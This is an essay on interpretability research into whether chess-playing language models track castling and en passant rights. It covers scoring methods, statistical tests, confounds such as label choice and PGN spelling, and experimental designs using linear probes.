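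Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking World States with Language Models*, point out that deleting a king can change only one character of a FEN line while leaving a position that makes no sense. They gave GPT-4o 10,000 Lichess games in PGN, cut off after 5 to 50 moves, and asked for the FEN line. To score an answer, they played random legal moves from the predicted position and checked whether the same moves were legal from the true one. For four-move sequences, this score, which they call precision, averaged about 0.6 in the shortest games and 0.015 in the longest. They also define recall, which starts from the true position instead.

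Errors in hidden state change this method's scores only slightly. In the rook game without repetition given earlier, White has lost the kingside right and has 32 legal moves. If a model wrongly writes a `K`, the predicted position allows 33. Precision is then 97% after one ply and roughly 94% after four, since White gets a second chance to castle on the third ply. Recall is 100%, because the predicted position allows every move that the true one does. If a bishop stays on f1 throughout, the mistake changes neither score. The very low scores that Harang and colleagues report must come mostly from larger errors, such as misplaced pieces.

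Walker and Lyons came close to a direct comparison, since their networks have a separate output for each of the four castling rights, but they report castling only as part of a pooled score for the rules. Their code and data are public, so anyone could retrain a network and score the four outputs separately. The smaller networks would be better for detecting a difference, because the largest make hardly any errors on human games. At about 8 million parameters, the transformer gets the complete state right after 74.4% of moves in those games, and Gated DeltaNet after 99.1%.

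### Whether the gap is larger than chance

With 1,000 independent hard cases per side, the standard error of the difference between 94% and 90% is:

`√(0.94 × 0.06 ÷ 1,000 + 0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 1,000) = 0.0121`

The gap of 4 points is about 3.3 standard errors, which would rarely happen by chance. With 100 cases per side, the standard error is 3.8 points, so the same gap is only about one standard error. A researcher needs about 720 independent cases per side to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of this size at the usual 5% threshold.

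Hard cases from the same game are far from independent. Suppose the 1,000 cases on each side come from 50 games with 20 cases each. The variance then grows by a factor of:

`1 + (m − 1) · ρ`

Here `m` is the number of cases per game and `ρ` is the correlation between errors in the same game. If `ρ` is 0.8, the factor is 16.2, so the standard error rises to 4.9 points and the gap is only 0.8 standard errors. The 1,000 cases then contain about as much information as 62 independent ones.

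Resampling whole games accounts for `ρ`, so a researcher doesn't have to estimate it. Walker and Lyons draw 10,000 games at random from their 10,000 test games, allowing repeats, and recompute the score. They do this 10,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. For castling, each round should recompute the kingside and queenside accuracies and record the difference, because the two sets of errors may rise and fall together. A king move destroys both castling rights, so a single position can be a hard case for both.

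Recording a range for the difference between two scores can reveal a gap that the range for each score would hide. Two versions of Gated DeltaNet scored 98.71% and 98.87% on random games cut to human lengths. The ranges for these scores overlap, but the range for their difference, 0.06 to 0.25 points, excludes zero.

These ranges cover variation in the choice of test games but not variation between training runs, as Walker and Lyons note. A network retrained from different random weights might show no gap, or a gap in the opposite direction. Supporting a claim about what training on human games produces therefore requires several networks. The number of comparisons also matters. The four castling rights form six pairs, and testing each pair at eight layers makes 48 comparisons. Two or three of these would pass the 5% threshold by chance even if every right were equally easy to decode.

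### Different mixes of hard cases

A probe can be equally good at both sides and still show the gap. The accuracies and counts here are invented:

| How White lost the right | Probe's accuracy | Kingside cases | Queenside cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| King moved and returned | 98% | 200 | 200 |
| Rook moved and returned | 86% | 100 | 400 |
| Overall accuracy | | 94% | 90% |

The king cases are the same 200 positions in both columns. The sides differ only in that the queen's rook moved out and back more often than the king's rook. Comparing the sides within each row removes the gap.

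Uneven numbers in the training data are harder to spot, because they change the accuracies themselves. If the probe was trained on 5,000 hard kingside cases and 500 hard queenside ones, it may have learned the queenside cases less well. The researcher can discard kingside cases until each cause has equal numbers of kingside and queenside cases, then retrain the probe.

It is also possible to compare both sides on exactly the same board. All of these games begin 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Nc3 Nf6 4. d3 d6 5. Be3 Be7 6. Qd2 O-O:

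| Game | Continuation | White's rights |
|---|---|---|
| Bishop trip | 7. Be2 a6 8. Bd1 h6 9. Be2 Re8 | `KQ` |
| King's-rook trip | 7. Rg1 a6 8. Rh1 h6 9. Be2 Re8 | `Q` |
| Queen's-rook trip | 7. Rb1 a6 8. Ra1 h6 9. Be2 Re8 | `K` |
| King trip | 7. Kd1 a6 8. Ke1 h6 9. Be2 Re8 | none |

Every game reaches the same placement, `r1bqr1k1/1pp1bpp1/p1np1n1p/4p3/4P3/2NPBN2/PPPQBPPP/R3K2R`, with White to move. The games have the same number of plies and the same number of characters in PGN, and no game repeats a position. The squares between the king and both rooks are empty, and Black attacks none of the squares the king would cross. White can therefore castle immediately on any side where it still has the right.

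Each right is present in two of the four games and absent in the other two. If the gap remains over many sets like this one, neither base rates nor piece placement can explain it.

### A label that mixes the right with legality

If the labels record whether castling is legal now, queenside castling becomes harder to probe than kingside. Kingside castling depends on six facts: the castling right, two empty squares and three squares that are not attacked. Queenside castling depends on seven, because a third square must be empty. Suppose a probe gets each fact right 99% of the time, errors are independent, and any error changes the answer. The probe would then be 94.1% accurate on the kingside and 93.2% on the queenside. Under these assumptions, the extra condition lowers accuracy by about one percentage point, so it would not explain a four-point gap.

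Another complication on the queenside, which the count leaves out, is that an attack on b1 doesn't prevent castling. The kingside has no such exception, since the king crosses or lands on every square between it and the rook.

A Black rook on b8 with the b-file open attacks b1, but this alone does not stop White from castling queenside. If a legality probe outputs "no" in this position and "yes" after the rook moves away, it has probably learned a simpler rule, that every square between king and rook must be safe. That rule is correct on the kingside, so a network that used one mechanism for both sides could do worse on the queenside than one that learned each side separately.

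To test whether the label causes the gap, the researcher can train two probes on the same positions. One takes its label from `has_queenside_castling_rights` in python-chess, and the other from the library's list of legal moves. If the gap appears only with the second label, it concerns the conditions visible on the board, not the record of earlier moves.

### Less reason to learn the queenside

White can normally castle kingside on move 4 at the earliest, after moving a pawn, a knight and a bishop. Castling queenside takes until at least move 5 because the queen has to move too. Human players castle kingside much more often, but papers on chess probes don't seem to report the counts. Counting them in the training games is easy, although a plain search for `O-O` also finds every `O-O-O`.

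The number of castling moves is only part of the incentive. A network that predicts moves benefits from tracking a lost right only where it would otherwise expect the player to castle. If it gives castling a probability *q* in a position where castling is illegal, it wastes that probability, and its loss is higher by:

`−log₂(1 − q)`

If a network gives kingside castling a probability of 60% based on the piece positions, ignoring that the right has been lost adds 1.32 bits to its loss on that move. If it gives queenside castling a probability of 10%, the same mistake adds 0.15 bits, about a ninth as much. Training would then push the network much harder to track the kingside right, even if the hard cases were equally common on both sides.

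In random games every legal move is equally likely, so players' preference for kingside castling plays no part. Balogh and Jelasity trained networks of the same design on random and human games, so a researcher could probe both on the same hard cases. If the incentive explanation is right, the gap between kingside and queenside castling should be smaller in the networks trained on random games. Some gap might remain, because queenside castling is legal less often, since three squares take longer to clear than two.

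Walker and Lyons provide another check by training networks on the labels. They weight all four castling labels equally after every move, whether or not a player would want to castle. A difference between kingside and queenside results in their networks therefore could not come from players' preference for one castling move, but it could come from how often each kind of hard case appears in the training games.

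### Spelling

PGN records kingside castling as `O-O` and queenside castling as `O-O-O`. At the start of a move, a network that writes PGN one character at a time, like Karvonen's, therefore needs only the total probability that the player will castle. It has to distinguish the sides only after writing `O-O`, when a hyphen comes next if the player castled queenside.

The activation at the start of a move might contain a good record of whether White can castle at all, but a weaker record of which side White can castle on. A probe trained there could do better on the kingside because the kingside right usually determines whether White can castle at all. If so, the gap between kingside and queenside accuracy should shrink when the researcher appends `O-O` to each test game and reads the activation after the final `O`. The probe also needs training at that point, because a direction that works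 at the start of a move may not work in the middle of one.

UCI avoids the overlap, since `e1g1` and `e1c1` have the same length. But with one token per square, both moves still begin with `e1`, so the network can output the first token before selecting a side. The networks of Walker and Lyons use one token per move, so the first token already specifies the side.

Comparing a PGN network with a UCI network would not isolate the effect of how castling is spelled, because UCI also shows where each rook came from. Orekhov (2024), in *You Shall Know a Piece by the Company It Keeps*, trained word vectors on 5.4 million games in a notation with the same problem. The notation writes castling as a king move, such as `Ke1g1`, but it also gives the start square of every other move. A cleaner experiment would keep PGN, replace only the two castling symbols, each with its own unused character, and train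 a new network on the altered games. The replacement has to start with `O-O-O`, because replacing `O-O` first would also change part of every `O-O-O`.

Castling on either side uses up both of White's castling rights, so the network doesn't have to distinguish the two moves to track those rights. Spelling therefore can't explain errors after White has castled.

### One rule or many heuristics

If the gap survives all these checks, the network may have learned separate patterns, such as "after `Rg1`, don't castle kingside", with fewer or weaker ones for the queenside.

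The 2024 post *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* made this kind of explanation well known. It concluded that Othello-GPT works out the board with many separate rules, each covering a small part of it. A single procedure for Othello would follow every line from the new disc and flip the opponent's discs up to the next disc of the player's own colour. A local rule might instead be that if a player has just moved to a4, and b4 and c4 are occupied, then b4 now belongs to that player. This rule is often right, but it can be wrong if none of the player's own discs completes the line.

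This finding is compatible with the view that Othello-GPT has a model of the board. The network computes the board with heuristics, but it may still use the result to choose moves. Baldwin's edits to the board representation support this, because they changed the predicted moves almost perfectly. The design of a transformer also makes local rules likely. It has no loop that runs over the squares, so it can't apply the same short procedure to each line in turn, as an ordinary program would.

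Whether the network's local rules cover every case is still in dispute. A large enough collection gives the correct answer in every legal game, and it's hard to see what "heuristic" still implies in that case. If the rules have gaps, the network will fail in positions where none of them applies, even if those positions look simple to a chess player.

A network can fully track White's kingside castling right by separately detecting king moves, moves of the h1 rook and captures of that rook, and there is no deeper principle for it to learn. FEN stores the four castling rights as separate letters, and chess programs commonly store them as separate bits.

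The heuristics explanation makes a prediction that the incentive explanation does not. If the network learned patterns one by one, its accuracy should depend on the route the rook took. While White's king is on e1, the king's rook can move along the first rank only to f1 or g1, but the queen's rook can move to b1, c1 or d1. Each rook can also move up its own file. A researcher can count how often each route occurs in the training games and plot accuracy against that count. If separate patterns cause the gap, accuracy should be about the same for queenside and kingside routes that are equally common. If the network has less reason to track the queenside, accuracy should be lower on every queenside route.

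### What transfer between sides can show

An obvious test for a shared rule is to train a probe on the kingside right and apply it to the queenside. But a network that tracks both rights perfectly should fail this test. The four games above show why:

| Game | Answer of a correct kingside probe | Answer of a probe that detects any rook or king trip |
|---|---|---|
| Bishop trip | kept | kept |
| King's-rook trip | lost | lost |
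| Queen's-rook trip | kept | lost |
| King trip | lost | lost |
| Correct for the kingside | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Correct for the queenside | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

The correct kingside probe gets half the queenside answers right, the same as guessing. The cruder probe transfers better because it doesn't distinguish between the rooks, so high transfer would be a bad sign here.

Comparing the directions of the two probes is difficult for a similar reason. Suppose the network stores three events at right angles to one another: the king has moved, the king's rook has gone, and the queen's rook has gone. The kingside probe combines the king event with the king's rook event, and the queenside probe combines it with the queen's rook event. If the weights are equal, the cosine between the probes is 0.5. If the network instead stores the two castling rights at right angles, the cosine is 0. So a lower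 cosine can mean that the network has applied more of the rule by combining the events into rights. Training the probes on ordinary games makes the comparison even less clear, because both directions will include the position of White's king.

A better test uses many sets of the four games. The researcher averages the activations for each kind of trip, then subtracts the bishop-trip average from each of the others. If the network stores castling rights, the difference for king trips should be close to the sum of the differences for the two rook trips, since a king move loses both rights. If it stores events, the king difference should point in a different direction from that sum. The sets need to vary which squares the pieces visit and how long ago they returned, or the differences will mostly reflect the text of the last few moves.

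Transfer between colours is easier to interpret than transfer between kingside and queenside, because Black's kingside castling exactly mirrors White's, with the same number of squares and the same conditions, while queenside castling does not mirror kingside. If the network represents positions from the point of view of the player to move, a probe for "the player to move has the kingside right" that was trained only on White's turns should also work on Black's.

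A castling probe trained on one colour's turns could fail on the other's even if the network uses the same rule for both. In Karvonen's PGN setup, the probe reads White's turns at a period and Black's at a space, and that alone could make the activations differ. A board probe with "mine" and "yours" labels controls for this. If the board probe transfers between the colours and the castling probe doesn't, the network probably treats the two players' castling rights differently.

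Probing all four castling rights also helps explain the original gap between White's kingside and queenside. Complexity, incentive and spelling should all make the queenside harder for both colours. If there is no gap for Black, or the opposite one, White's gap is more likely to come from chance or from patterns specific to White.

The most direct evidence for a shared mechanism would come from changing it. Suppose a network often castles illegally after a rook has moved and returned. The researcher trains it a little further on games that contain only kingside hard cases, then tests it on the queenside. If both sides improve, they probably share some of the computation. However, the network might simply have learned to avoid castling on either side after any rook has moved and returned. The test therefore also needs games in which the queen's rook has moved and returned but kingside castling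 is still legal, where the probability of `O-O` should not fall.

### Castling rights last, en passant does not

En passant and castling need different explanations because they change in different ways. For White's kingside right, the update after each ply is:

`lost now = lost before OR king moved OR h1 rook moved or captured`

Because of the first term, a loss is permanent. En passant availability has no such term, so the network has to work it out afresh from the last move and the board. From this we can derive several predictions:

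| | Castling right | En passant |
|---|---|---|
| Layers, UCI | readable very early, from the squares named so far | readable once the network has identified the piece that moved |
| Layers, PGN | readable once the network has worked out which rook moved | readable once the network has located the pawn before its move |
| Longer games | may get worse as the loss recedes into the past | little change while the network still tracks the board |
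| An error | may last for dozens of plies | lasts one ply |

In PGN, `d5` doesn't show whether Black's pawn came from d7 or d6, so the network needs either a record of the previous board or a search of the earlier text for a pawn move to d6. An en passant probe should therefore not succeed much before the layer where a board probe can locate the pawns. A castling probe might succeed earlier, because while White's king is on e1, `Rf1` or `Rg1` usually shows which rook moved. Switching from PGN to UCI should help the en passant probe more than the castling probe, since `d7d5` shows the two-square advance.

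For castling, the time since the rook moved may matter more than the length of the game. If a layer averages equally over all earlier tokens, a single rook move makes up 5% of the average after 20 tokens and 0.5% after 200. A network that has learned to attend to particular moves can avoid this dilution. To test whether the time since the move matters, the researcher keeps the length of the game fixed and changes how early the rook moves.

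The curve has to be computed from the castling label alone. In the full random games of Walker and Lyons, the share of states that the largest Gated DeltaNet gets completely right falls from 86.8% between plies 160 and 180 to 13.2% between plies 240 and 260. The move counters are probably the cause again, since the network still gets 98.6% of the individual labels right in the later range.

Because a lost castling right never returns, researchers can also check the probe without labels. They run it after every ply of a game and count how often its answer changes from "lost" to "kept", a change the rules never allow. Many such reversals would suggest that the network re-estimates the right each time from the current position and text. Consistently wrong answers can also produce no reversals, so the count is useful only alongside accuracy on the hard cases.
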